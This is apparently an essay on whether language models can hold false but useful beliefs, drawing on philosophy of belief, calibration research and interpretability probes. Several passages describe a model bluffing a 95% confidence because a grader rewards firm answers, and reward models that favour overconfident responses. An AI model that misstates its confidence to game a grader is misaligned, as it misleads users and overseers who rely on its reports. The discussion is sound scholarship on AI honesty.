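# Whether language models can hold false but useful beliefs, and what their confidence and calibration can show

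## The question and the concepts it needs

A false belief sometimes helps the person who holds it. A patient who overestimates her chance of recovery may keep up exercises that a better-informed patient would abandon. Some philosophers now ask when such a belief is worth having. In *Why False Beliefs Are Not Always Bad*, Latham describes a University of Birmingham project, led by the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, whose working hypothesis is that false but useful beliefs exist. The question is harder to answer for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because researchers disagree about whether these models have beliefs at all.

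Suppose someone testing a language model asks it when the road bridge in a small town opened. The bridge opened in 1934, but the model outputs 1931 and, when asked how sure it is, outputs 95%. The grader cannot look up the date and gives this firm answer a higher mark than an answer that admits doubt would get.

The model could give this answer, and get credit for it, without holding a false belief. It may be guessing, having output the most likely of several years. It may be bluffing, giving 95% because firm answers score well even though its internal state represents the date as doubtful. Or it may be playing a role, such as an overconfident tour guide. The answer expresses a false but useful belief only if some state of the model represents the bridge as having opened in 1931, and the benefit comes from the model being in that state.

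### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers, a point in a space where tokens from similar contexts lie close together. A stack of processing blocks then revises these points based on the surrounding tokens. The final step computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

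To produce text, software draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Keeling and Street use the example of asking who directed the film *Fight Club*. The first draw may give "David" and the second "Fincher". For the bridge, suppose that the year 1931 gets a probability of 0.4, 1934 gets 0.3, and other years share the rest. Over many runs the model will print 1931 about four times in ten, but anyone who looks at a single run sees only one date, with no sign of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

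These probabilities apply to continuations of a text. A high probability means that text of this kind tends to continue this way, which often, but not always, coincides with the claim being true. The model samples the "95%" just as it samples the date, and nothing in the procedure forces it to agree with the 0.4. There is some evidence that stated confidence and probability do diverge inside the network. In the models that *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examines, a small set of internal components accounts for a substantial share of the inflation in stated confidence, and those components don't respond to whether the answer is correct.

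Training sets the probabilities in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and compare its prediction at each point with the token that actually followed. The less probability the network gave that token, the larger the penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (hundreds of billions of them, in Keeling and Street's account) to reduce the penalty. Pretraining therefore rewards good forecasts of text. If nine out of ten web pages about the bridge gave the same wrong date, 1931, a high probability for 1931 would be the right forecast. Even training data without mistakes would not prevent all errors. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, we should expect a pretrained model's error rate to be at least the fraction of those facts that appear only once in its data. If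 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training refines the resulting base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the main techniques. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised outputs less likely. When the reward represents human preference, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them. For mathematics and code, developers can reward verifiably correct answers.

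A preference-based reward could well favour the bridge answer, because all the reward models tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tended to favour responses with high stated confidence. A checker with the right date would give 1931 no reward, though its score might still not depend on the stated 95% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several schemes. The simplest gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Others also make the reward depend on the stated confidence, so that expressing honest doubt can increase it.

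Kalai and colleagues compare the plain scheme to a school exam. If a blank scores no better than a wrong answer, an unsure student does best to guess. But the exam does not reward her for misjudging how unsure she is, and the same holds for a model.

### Belief, acceptance and assertion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. More exactly, in this report a belief is a state that represents a proposition as true and guides what the system infers and does. The encyclopedia gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then brings it up when a video about molluscs comes on. A comparable state in a model would affect more than its answer to the one question about the bridge's date. The model would also output that the bridge was 20 years old in 1951,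 and it would accept as genuine a photograph of traffic on the bridge in 1932. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, treats consistent answers to related questions as a sign of a model's belief, so that a statement contradicting the belief can count as a lie.

Acceptance means treating a proposition as a premise for some purpose without being committed to its truth. A physicist may build years of research on a theory that she considers adequate for her work but not literally true. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one setting and not in another, and that acceptance differs from both mere supposition and pretence. A model writing brochures for the town council might use 1931, the date in the council's style sheet, in every calculation for that job and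 still give a historian 1934 in another conversation. The philosopher Cohen adds that acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing, whereas belief is involuntary and comes in degrees. It is unclear what "voluntary" would mean for a language model, so dependence on context is a more usable sign of acceptance in models.

Assertion is the act of claiming that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* separates the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with the content. Someone who tells a guest "There is beer in the fridge" asserts that there is, but someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" does not assert that it is raining. In this report, a model asserts something when it outputs a claim, such as the date of the bridge, whether or not it believes the claim. Many philosophers would find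 this definition too thin. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the view that asserting requires an intention, and that a system without intentions produces at most "quasi-assertions". The thin definition is convenient here because it leaves open whether a model has beliefs or intentions.

A person who asserts something normally presents herself as believing it, and language models have picked up this convention. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The sentence sounds absurd when a character called Robin sincerely asserts it, but not when she reads the first half off a worksheet and adds the rest as her own comment. Changing the first half from an assertion to a reading raised the share of answers calling the sentence sensible by 40 percentage points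 on average, and by 53 when the models reasoned before answering. But the models' judgements about what a speaker must believe did not match their own choices of what a speaker in that position would say, and their reasoning often cited the paradox by name. A model can evidently learn that assertions express beliefs as one more fact about language, so its own assertion about the bridge may still not express a belief.

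### Credence and action policy

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties credence to betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times likelier to be open than closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the restaurant is open. High credence is not obviously the same as belief. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still treat the matter as open.

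Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for something similar in models. They gave a model 16 differently framed requests about the same unknown, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and tested whether a single number between 0 and 1 could account for its responses. For highly capable models, it largely could. A value of 0.2 would mean that the model responds to all the requests as if the patient had a one in five chance of having the disease.

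What the model then does at a credence of 0.2 depends on its action policy, a rule for what to do at a given credence. Two walkers can agree that the chance of rain is 30%, yet only one takes an umbrella, because their policies differ. Smolin and Wilder varied the policy by instruction. If a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the model should act once its credence passes one third; if a missed case is 19 times as bad, it should act once its credence passes 5%. At a credence of 0.2, the model should therefore do nothing under the first instruction and act under the second. Weaker models also shifted their thresholds when the researchers reworded the same decision, and often needed a higher credence to act when acting meant placing a bet. Somebody who saw only the actions could easily mistake a change in policy for a change in credence.

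The bridge answer invites the same mistake. The table sets out what might lie behind it, with invented credences.

| What lies behind "1931, 95%" | Credence in 1931 | What further questions might bring out |
|---|---|---|
| A guess, with the 95% as a stock figure | 0.4, ahead of any other year | The model declines an even bet on 1931 |
| A bluff | 0.4 | The stated figure drops when a wrong answer at 95% costs points |
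| A role | Possibly close to 0 | Outside the role, the model outputs 1934 |
| An ordinary false belief | 0.95 | 1931 turns up in every related answer, but the belief itself brings no benefit |
| A false but useful belief | 0.95 | 1931 turns up in every related answer, and correcting the belief would cost something |

The fourth row describes a case that is easy to overlook. A model could be sincerely wrong about the bridge, in whatever sense a model can be, and get its high mark only for sounding confident. The grader would presumably have given the same mark to an answer of 1934 at 95% confidence, in which case the error did not help the model earn it.

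When a model plays a role, it is unclear whether a belief would belong to the trained model, a particular conversation with it, or the persona it has taken on. Smolin and Wilder offer one way to study this question. They had two models reason several times about the same case, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with the piece of reasoning that preceded them. So two conversations with the same model may differ in credence, and a false belief found in one of them need not belong to the model as a whole.

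### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain, and if her other probabilities match the frequency of rain similarly well. If it rains on only 60% of those days, she is overconfident.

One dry day after a forecast of 80% doesn't show that the forecaster is badly calibrated, and one wrong date is only weak evidence that the model is. About five in every hundred claims that a perfectly calibrated model makes at 95% are false, and its claim about the bridge could be one of them. Good calibration doesn't show much knowledge either. If it rains on 30% of days in her town, a forecaster can be calibrated by announcing 30% every morning without ever looking at the sky. Keeling and Street also take up a warning from earlier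 researchers that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person, in which case its figures need not reflect any credence of its own.

A model's stated confidence can also be no guide to whether a particular answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* (2026) reports a task in which six frontier models had to judge an author's age. For five of them, higher stated confidence was either unrelated to being right or associated with being wrong. Average confidence, however, differed considerably and very reliably between models. On that task, at least, a reader would learn more from a stated confidence of 95% about which model had answered than about whether the answer was right.

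### Useful for what, and to whom

"Useful" has at least three meanings here, and a false belief can be useful in one sense and harmful in another. Latham describes Jane, who is severely depressed, believes that nobody could love her, and takes a thoughtful present from her boyfriend as a sign of his guilt. The belief spares her the anxiety of having her self-image contradicted, but it harms her greatly in other ways.

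A false belief might help a model do its task better than it would without the belief. Suppose a model overestimates the chance that a hard problem has a short solution. It might keep searching where a model with an accurate estimate would stop, and so solve more problems. The wrong date for the bridge, by contrast, only helps the model score well with this grader, and it makes the model worse at dating photographs and working out the bridge's age.

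A belief might instead be useful in the sense that training selects for it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the network helped to produce a rewarded output, so if a false internal state raises the reward, training will tend to preserve it, even if nobody wanted what the reward measures. The grader in the bridge case could select for false beliefs in this way, but only if holding them helps the model to sound firm. If the model can sound equally firm while its credence stays at 0.4, the grader's marks favour the policy of sounding firm but give the false belief no advantage.

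A false belief may benefit the people who build or use the system. A developer might want a model to hold a false belief about how to make a dangerous substance, so that its instructions fail for anyone who tries to misuse them. The model would do worse on chemistry questions, and ordinary training for accuracy would work against the belief. In the bridge case, by contrast, training may favour the firm wrong date, while a local historian who copies it into a book is worse off.

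## What philosophers require of a false but useful belief

Few philosophers deny that a false belief can comfort someone or keep a patient doing her exercises. Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief can also help its holder know or understand more, and whether the help comes from the belief itself.

### Six conditions

Pritchard (2017), in *Epistemically useful false beliefs*, sets a strict standard. A person must genuinely believe a false claim, and the belief must be epistemically useful, meaning that it improves the person's grasp of the truth. This benefit must last over the long term and arise systematically from the false belief itself.

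Pritchard uses "belief" to mean a commitment to the truth of a claim, of the kind that knowing it would involve. A person can't have this commitment while being agnostic about the claim, or keep it after discovering that they have no grounds at all for the claim. Any attitude that remains after that discovery is something else, such as wishful thinking. A patient who tells her friends that she knows the odds but has decided to think she will recover may benefit from thinking so, but she doesn't hold a useful false belief in this sense.

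The restriction to epistemic benefits excludes cases where people overrate their looks or talents and are happier for it. The long-term condition excludes lucky mistakes. Someone may make two arithmetical errors that cancel out and get the right answer, but the same carelessness will give her wrong answers later.

Pritchard argues that the benefit must arise from the belief itself. He uses the example of Mr Magoo, a very short-sighted cartoon character who escapes one accident after another by luck. An inquirer could be lucky in the same way, with many false beliefs and consistently good results. Or a helpful demon might make sure that all her false beliefs led her to truths. The demon's help would be reliable, but it would have nothing to do with what she believed.

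We can't decide whether a false belief is useful by counting the true beliefs it leads to, because some truths matter more than others. Pritchard imagines two doors, one leading to the number of hairs on your head and the other to how to unify general relativity with quantum theory. Each leads to one truth, but anyone who cares about truth would open the second. He offers no measure of epistemic value to replace counting, so his standard is hard to apply when a false belief leads to many minor truths but blocks a few important ones.

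### Useful falsehoods in science

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that good science relies on claims that are not strictly true. One of her best-known examples is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T by the equation PV = nRT, where R is a constant. The equation would hold exactly for a gas whose molecules took up no space and did not attract one another. No real gas has such molecules, so the law is false of every real gas.

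The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules take up no space, and how much this matters depends on the conditions. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, 28 grams of nitrogen fill about 24 litres, and the molecules themselves take up roughly 0.04 litres, less than 0.2%. If a pump compresses the same gas to a quarter of a litre, they take up about 16%. A chemist who knows that the law is an idealisation will switch to a better equation long before the gas is that compressed.

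Pritchard replies that this chemist does not believe the law. She accepts it, or is merely willing to suppose it, because it is close enough to the truth for her purposes. She makes no error, so the case involves no false belief.

He then considers a defence of Elgin, that some scientists presumably believe the law because they have never realised it is an idealisation. But these scientists would do the same calculations as their better-informed colleagues, so believing the law gives them nothing that accepting it would not. The belief could also do harm by leading them to rule out options that a scientist aware of the law's limits would keep open.

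The defender can instead compare a scientist who believes the law with one who has no gas law at all, and the believer is surely better off. Pritchard grants the advantage but thinks it is temporary, like a stage in teaching. A pupil learning about evolution may come away thinking that humans literally are monkeys. A sensible teacher might let this pass for a while to avoid dampening the pupil's enthusiasm, but would eventually correct it. Likewise, a scientist who believes Newton's mechanics without qualification may get the right answers as long as she studies only medium-sized objects. Pritchard attributes this to luck, since the same principles would mislead her about subatomic particles.

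The appeal to luck is not entirely convincing. An engineer who designs only bridges stays within the safe range mainly because of her job. But another argument supports the same conclusion. Newton's equations work for her because they are very accurate at the scale of bridges, and her false belief that they hold at every scale contributes nothing to her success.

Elgin's best reply is to give up the word "belief" and keep the rest. Her claim is about scientific understanding, and it is still striking if that understanding depends on claims scientists know to be false. The comparison with teaching also fits her cases badly, because pupils eventually drop the idea that humans are monkeys, while physicists who have more accurate equations keep using the ideal gas law. They do so partly because it shows what all thin gases have in common. At a given volume and temperature, the pressure depends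 on how many molecules there are and hardly at all on what kind they are. A falsehood can therefore have lasting epistemic value, but a scientist can benefit from it without believing it. So the reply defends Elgin's account of science but doesn't provide an example of a useful false belief.

### Helpful ignorance and hinge commitments

Psychologists have found that incidental features of a situation influence people more than one would expect. A smell, for example, can make them more generous to beggars. Some of these influences may improve thinking. When people are asked which of two cities is larger, they often choose the one whose name they recognise, and this shortcut is fairly reliable. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer points out that foreigners sometimes answer more accurately than locals, because the other facts locals know about the cities can mislead them.

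Pritchard looks for a false belief here and doesn't find one. Somebody could believe that familiar names always belong to larger places, but few people do, and those who do would gain nothing from it, since they would use the shortcut anyway. The belief might even hurt them. A woman from a small village could conclude that her village was larger than a city she had never heard of. The foreigner benefits from lacking certain beliefs, which is different from having a false one.

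Wittgenstein's last notebooks describe a candidate that is harder to give up. He argued that inquiry depends on certainties we don't question, as a door depends on hinges that stay put. A typical example is the certainty that the earth existed long before one's own birth. We don't arrive at these hinge commitments by reasoning, and we wouldn't give them up if we learned that we had no reasons for them. Yet without some such commitments, nobody could weigh evidence about anything else, so they would be useful to an inquirer even if they were false.

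Pritchard argues that this usefulness is epistemic as well as practical, because being able to reason at all is an epistemic benefit. In Pascal's wager, by contrast, the benefit of believing in God is only practical and gives no evidence that God exists. Pritchard concedes that hinge commitments may be false and still be epistemically useful, systematically and over the long term. But he denies that they are beliefs, since a belief in his sense would not survive the recognition that it had no rational basis.

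Whether a false hinge commitment could meet Pritchard's standard depends on how responsive to reasons a state must be to count as a belief. If a belief need only represent a claim as true and guide inference and action, a false hinge commitment would qualify, and at least one possible case would meet the standard. It would be an odd case, because a person whose hinges were false would be wrong about most other things too. Pritchard says that going through candidates one at a time does not prove that no useful false belief exists.

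### When a false belief is adaptive

In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett ask whether evolution could have disposed people to hold certain false beliefs, which they call misbeliefs. They measure usefulness by survival and reproduction. Their notion of belief is looser than Pritchard's: a state of an organism that embodies its endorsement of some state of affairs as actual. An evolved misbelief must have been systematically adaptive. If a person missed a doomed flight because she had the wrong departure time, her error saved her life, but natural selection cannot act on one-off accidents. The misbelief must also provide more benefit than a cautious or bold action policy could, and it must itself be adaptive rather than a by-product of something else that is.

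They illustrate the idea with a computer program that solves physics problems using Newton's laws. It gives the right answer about a falling apple and the wrong answer about the mass of an apple moving close to the speed of light. The program has not broken down, and its designer may have known about the limitation and chosen Newton's laws because they were easier and cheaper to implement. But the wrong answers themselves benefit no one.

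A car's wing mirror comes closer. Its curved surface makes other vehicles look farther away than they are, but drivers are better off with it than with a flat mirror because it shows them more of the road. The distortion is still only a side effect of the wider view, and drivers would lose nothing if a manufacturer could provide the same view without it.

The third machine is imaginary: an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night and corrects itself later in the day. The error is useful because it gives the owner extra time to get going, but only until she notices it. After that, she will subtract the ten minutes and go back to sleep. McKay and Dennett think that minds face the same difficulty. People who put on glasses that invert or distort what they see move clumsily at first, but within days they act almost normally because they have adjusted to the false signals.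 A useful falsehood can last only if whatever receives it is poor at remembering where its information comes from or at revising how much to trust it.

The requirement about action policies rules out many familiar examples. An animal that eats many kinds of food benefits from avoiding anything that might be poisonous, because missing a meal does little harm and eating poison can kill. The animal could do this equally well with an accurate estimate of the danger and a cautious policy, much as people look before crossing a road they are almost sure is empty. Evolution therefore need not make it overestimate the danger.

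The same examples can fail to qualify because the false beliefs may be only by-products of a useful system. A smoke detector that often gives false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms themselves are not useful, and a detector that made neither mistake would be better still. Likewise, a mind that errs on the safe side may be well designed even though its individual errors are a drawback.

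McKay and Dennett reject several other candidates because the evidence is too thin or the benefit comes from elsewhere:

- Belief in gods who punish cheats might make people behave better. In some experiments, people who had just handled religious words were more generous or cheated less, but the words may have worked by calling kindness to mind, with no help from any belief in a watching god.
- Liars who believe their own lies might be more convincing. In a preliminary study, however, strangers were if anything less inclined to trust people who scored high on self-deception.
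- A patient who takes a sugar pill may get better because he thinks it is medicine. On the account that McKay and Dennett favour, the body saves its resources until there are signs of help and then mounts a full immune response. Those signs were mostly genuine when the mechanism evolved, and the sugar pill exploits it in the way that saccharine exploits a taste for sugar.

### Positive illusions and their critics

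The only candidates that meet the requirements are positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's future and the people one loves. McKay and Dennett cite a study in which 95% of people rated their partner more favourably than the average partner, and another in which 86% of parents credited their own child with more good qualities than the average child. Such beliefs could plausibly strengthen a couple's bond and make parents more devoted.

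Rating oneself better than average is not always an error. A few terrible drivers pull the average down, so most drivers may be better than average. In their reply to critics, *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett acknowledge this but point out that most people also rate themselves above average on traits without such a lopsided distribution.

Their most striking evidence comes from a late-1980s study of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Two thirds of the men had died by the end of the study. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and how healthy the men felt. Lower physical stress may explain such effects, since healthy adults who think unusually well of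 themselves show smaller cardiovascular reactions to stress and recover from it faster.

These beliefs are supposed to be just as useful when they are true. A parent who believes their child is exceptional gets the same benefit whether or not the child is. In McKay and Dennett's account, evolution produced a tendency to form certain beliefs without good grounds, and some of those beliefs happen to be false.

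The AIDS study is suggestive but weak evidence that the optimism itself prolonged life, because the researchers did not experimentally change the men's beliefs. Some men may have sensed a decline that the researchers' measures missed, and that decline could have caused both their acceptance and their earlier death.

The psychologist Carol Dweck and colleagues did change a belief and observe a benefit. They taught some students that intelligence can grow, and these students improved more than a control group that also received extra help. But McKay and Dennett note that the belief may be true, so it is not clearly a misbelief.

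The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose account of biological function McKay and Dennett rely on, doubts that even positive illusions qualify. Biological mechanisms often fail, as when a barnacle sweeps the water a hundred times for one scrap of food, so an error's being common doesn't show that evolution favoured it. Even if the error is also useful, its usefulness may not be why it is common. It also isn't obvious which effects are useful in the evolutionary sense. A dying person who depended on relatives' care may have gained no reproductive benefit from living a few more months. Millikan also asks why false beliefs would evolve to make people try harder when stronger motivation could have evolved instead.

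McKay and Dennett agree that usefulness doesn't prove that a belief evolved because it was useful. But they reply that biologists can often test such claims, though some tests would take thousands of years of observation. They answer the question about motivation by saying that evolution often compensates for a flaw instead of repairing it, perhaps because some constraint makes the repair impossible or too demanding. They admit that no one yet knows whether it is easier for a mind to misinform itself than to keep accurate information and adjust its policies to the risk, even though their case for evolved misbelief depends on the answer.

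The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the psychologist Steven Jay Lynn think that McKay and Dennett found too few useful falsehoods and chose the wrong ones. In their view, cultures are full of false claims, such as that an enemy has no compassion even for its own members, which people hold because of the behaviour they motivate. But they consider the evidence for positive illusions weak. A review that began with more than 15,000 studies found that self-esteem had little connection with success in relationships and no consistent connection with smoking or drug abuse. In a nine-year study of more than a thousand patients with advanced head and neck cancer, hopeful patients lived no longer than those who were losing hope.

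McKay and Dennett reply to the point about self-esteem that they never claimed unlimited self-regard was adaptive. "Self-esteem" covers several conditions, including a defensive kind in which people think well of themselves consciously but not unconsciously, and they expect benefits only where conscious and unconscious self-esteem agree. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain why hope made no difference to the cancer patients. Their claim about the health benefits of illusion is less secure than their claim about love and parenting, and they call for more research on whether these illusions appear reliably where they would be adaptive.

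Schloss and Murray (2010) are convinced by the case against many of the rejected candidates, but they dispute McKay and Dennett's conclusion from it that true beliefs are generally adaptive. Even if there are few kinds of adaptive misbelief, people may hold many beliefs of those kinds. Many other false beliefs may have no effect on reproduction, in which case selection would not remove them.

The philosopher Keith Frankish raises the objection with the widest reach, suggesting that people may accept positive illusions as a matter of policy without believing them. McKay and Dennett take this seriously and think the experiment he sketches to test it is well worth pursuing. They argue against a similar proposal with the example of two opponents who each enter a match convinced they will win. At least one of them is wrong, and both may play better for the confidence. But a player could commit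 completely while privately giving herself a 40% chance of winning, and it would be hard to use a questionnaire to distinguish her from a player who was convinced.

### Epistemic innocence

By Pritchard's long-term standard, a belief that misleads its holder overall has little to recommend it, even if it gives her something she badly needs at the time. Bortolotti's notion of epistemic innocence is meant for such cases. A belief is epistemically innocent if adopting it brings a significant epistemic benefit that the person could not have obtained otherwise, though the belief may still be false, unsupported and harmful.

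McKay and Dennett discuss a case that could fit this notion. BX, a gifted musician, became quadriplegic after a car accident. His partner broke off all contact and began a new relationship, but BX developed the delusion that the partner was still faithful to him. The clinician who described the case thought that the delusion protected him from overwhelming depression. This psychological benefit is also an epistemic one if it keeps him able to talk with other people, take in information and keep learning about his situation. The delusion would be innocent in Bortolotti's sense if nothing else available to BX could have done this for him.

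Innocence is easier to meet than Pritchard's standard, because it compares the belief with the alternatives the person had at the time. A more accurate and equally consoling thought does not count against BX's delusion if he could not have formed it. This also makes innocence hard to establish, since it requires knowing what else BX could have believed or accepted. McKay and Dennett also warn that this is a single case, which the clinician interpreted after the event. BX had severe head injuries, so his delusion may have resulted from brain damage and served no purpose.

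### Five tests for any system

These arguments suggest five tests for whether a person, an animal or a machine has a false but useful belief. Anyone applying them must first specify who the belief is supposed to benefit and over what period, because a delusion that helps a patient through a terrible month may ruin the following year.

1. Is it believed? The claim should guide inferences and choices in settings where nobody rewards the system for repeating it. A chemist who abandons the ideal gas law at high pressure was only accepting it.

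2. Is it false? Researchers need to know the facts independently, and to judge a degree of belief they need more than one outcome.

3. Does removing it do harm? The best evidence comes from correcting the belief while leaving everything else as it was. If researchers only compare those who have the belief with those who lack it, some hidden difference between the groups may explain the result, as it might in the AIDS study.

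4. Does the benefit come from the belief itself? If a system could keep the benefit and lose the error, as a driver could with an undistorted wide-angle mirror, the error was a by-product. The benefit also comes from elsewhere if a quite different false belief would have earned the same reward, as with Pritchard's demon.

5. Would acceptance or an action policy do as well? One can give the system an accurate estimate together with a reason to act boldly or cautiously, and see whether it does as well as before. Had the player who gave herself a 40% chance played just as well as her convinced opponent, the conviction would have been unnecessary.

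## Whether a language model has beliefs that could be false

Testing whether someone believes a claim makes sense only if they can have beliefs at all. Patients and physicists clearly can, but several philosophers doubt that language models can. One of their arguments would imply that when a model outputs "The bridge opened in 1931" and the bridge opened in a different year, the output isn't false, because it doesn't mean anything.

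### Tracking truth in order to predict text

Some critics conclude that nothing in a language model could amount to a belief, because pretraining rewards good predictions of text whether or not the text is true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans for passing on their genes rather than for believing truths, yet humans track the truth in many areas. Herrmann and Levinstein hypothesise that a model might likewise represent which statements are true because this helps it predict what people write. There is strong evidence that models represent colours and spatial relations, and they could represent truth too. If they don't, Herrmann and Levinstein see little use in talking about a model's beliefs.

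Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the network to find out whether a language model has beliefs. Bets can reveal a person's credences, but a model can't collect winnings, and almost all it does is produce text. Researchers can, however, read and change every number in the network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the network uses to compute its output. Their criteria for such a state are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser extent.

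Accuracy means that the state mostly matches the facts on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. To test it, researchers give the model statements known to be true or false and train a probe, a small classifier, to identify the true ones from the model's internal activations. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did this well, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had apparently learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

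Coherence means that the state respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. A state that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. But many other properties, such as being true in some imaginary world, are just as coherent as truth.

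Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's internal state works across subjects. A researcher could test this by training a probe on sentences about cities and trying it on sentences about plants. Marks and Tegmark found that even when all the sentences were about cities, truth sometimes seemed to lie along different directions in the network's activations for affirmative and negative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. They add that uniformity partly reflects what researchers can currently measure. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way that better tools could read.

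Use means that the state affects the output as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If a researcher alters the state so that it marks "75 is bigger than 50" as false, the model should recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one. In a similar test on a simple task, Marks and Tegmark altered what they took to be the state for truth and checked whether the model still classified statements correctly. No comparable test yet covers the many other ways a model might use a belief.

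### Correctness and interpretation

A language model's internal state could represent the world and guide the model's outputs without being a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, compare imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant with believing it. If you aren't the chef, the belief is defective but the imagining isn't. The belief would be defective even though it might make you more confident in the kitchen. On this view, a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.

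Hofweber and colleagues argue that the states of a purely pretrained model aren't subject to a standard of truth, because their purpose is to help predict the training text. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text best, it would serve that purpose perfectly. On their account, the picture would be useful and false, but it wouldn't be a belief.

Later training can change this if human raters reward truthful answers, because the network's states then gain the further function of being true and may become beliefs. Input from a camera could have the same effect, as could training text that developers select because it is true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the link to truth may be too loose, since raters can only reward what they believe.

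Their account creates a problem for false but useful beliefs. Suppose post-training strengthens a false state because raters like the firm answers it produces. The reasoning they apply to pretraining would imply that the state's function is to please raters, so what makes it useful would also stop it from being a belief. A defender could answer that the standard applies to a kind of state and not to each instance. Proud parents overrate their child using the same capacity for belief that they use to judge the weather, and the function of that capacity is to get things right, even if evolution favoured this particular error. A model with a general way of tracking truth could make the same kind of error.

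The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a less demanding, interpretive view, on which a system has beliefs to the extent that attributing them helps us understand and predict it. In a passage that Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, he says we could call a raccoon's state a "registration" or a "data-structure", but we would still predict the animal's behaviour by reasoning about what it believes. The paper adds conditions from Newen and Starzak. The state must carry information and not be tied to a particular motive, so that it can combine with different goals, and the system should respond to new information and show some logical consistency. A system can meet these conditions to different degrees, and Hase and colleagues warn that a very strict standard would exclude many beliefs that people sincerely express.

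The interpretive view allows for false beliefs. If a raccoon keeps returning to an emptied bin, the simplest explanation is that it believes there is food inside. But the view also requires coherent behaviour, and the models of 2021 did poorly on this. Models with about 100 million parameters scored under 70% on consistency between paraphrases, and changing one of a model's answers often changed unrelated ones.

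Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, later tested larger models on sets of three statements, such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings". A model that agreed with the first two counted as coherent if it also agreed with the third. They concluded that models can show fairly accurate and coherent beliefs on such questions, though they warn that multiple-choice answers give limited evidence. Such answers would not settle the bridge case, because a model that gave 1931 without believing it could also answer yes to every question that followed from that date. An interpreter would need more varied evidence, such as what the model does when the date matters to a task and nobody has asked about it.

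### Bare models and working systems

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking which country lies south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob and a simple chatbot both answer Burundi, but Shanahan argues that only Bob knows this in the full sense. He says the network inside the chatbot registers at most that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words, and that treating this as knowledge of geography is a category mistake. Similarly, a model can register that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, but it makes no sense to say that anyone knows that twinkle twinkle little.

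Attributing beliefs to the whole chatbot is not a category mistake, but Shanahan thinks a simple chatbot still lacks them. It can't check its words against anything outside itself, as a person can by consulting a book, arguing with a friend or going to look. It contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, and nobody literally thinks that an encyclopedia believes its entries.

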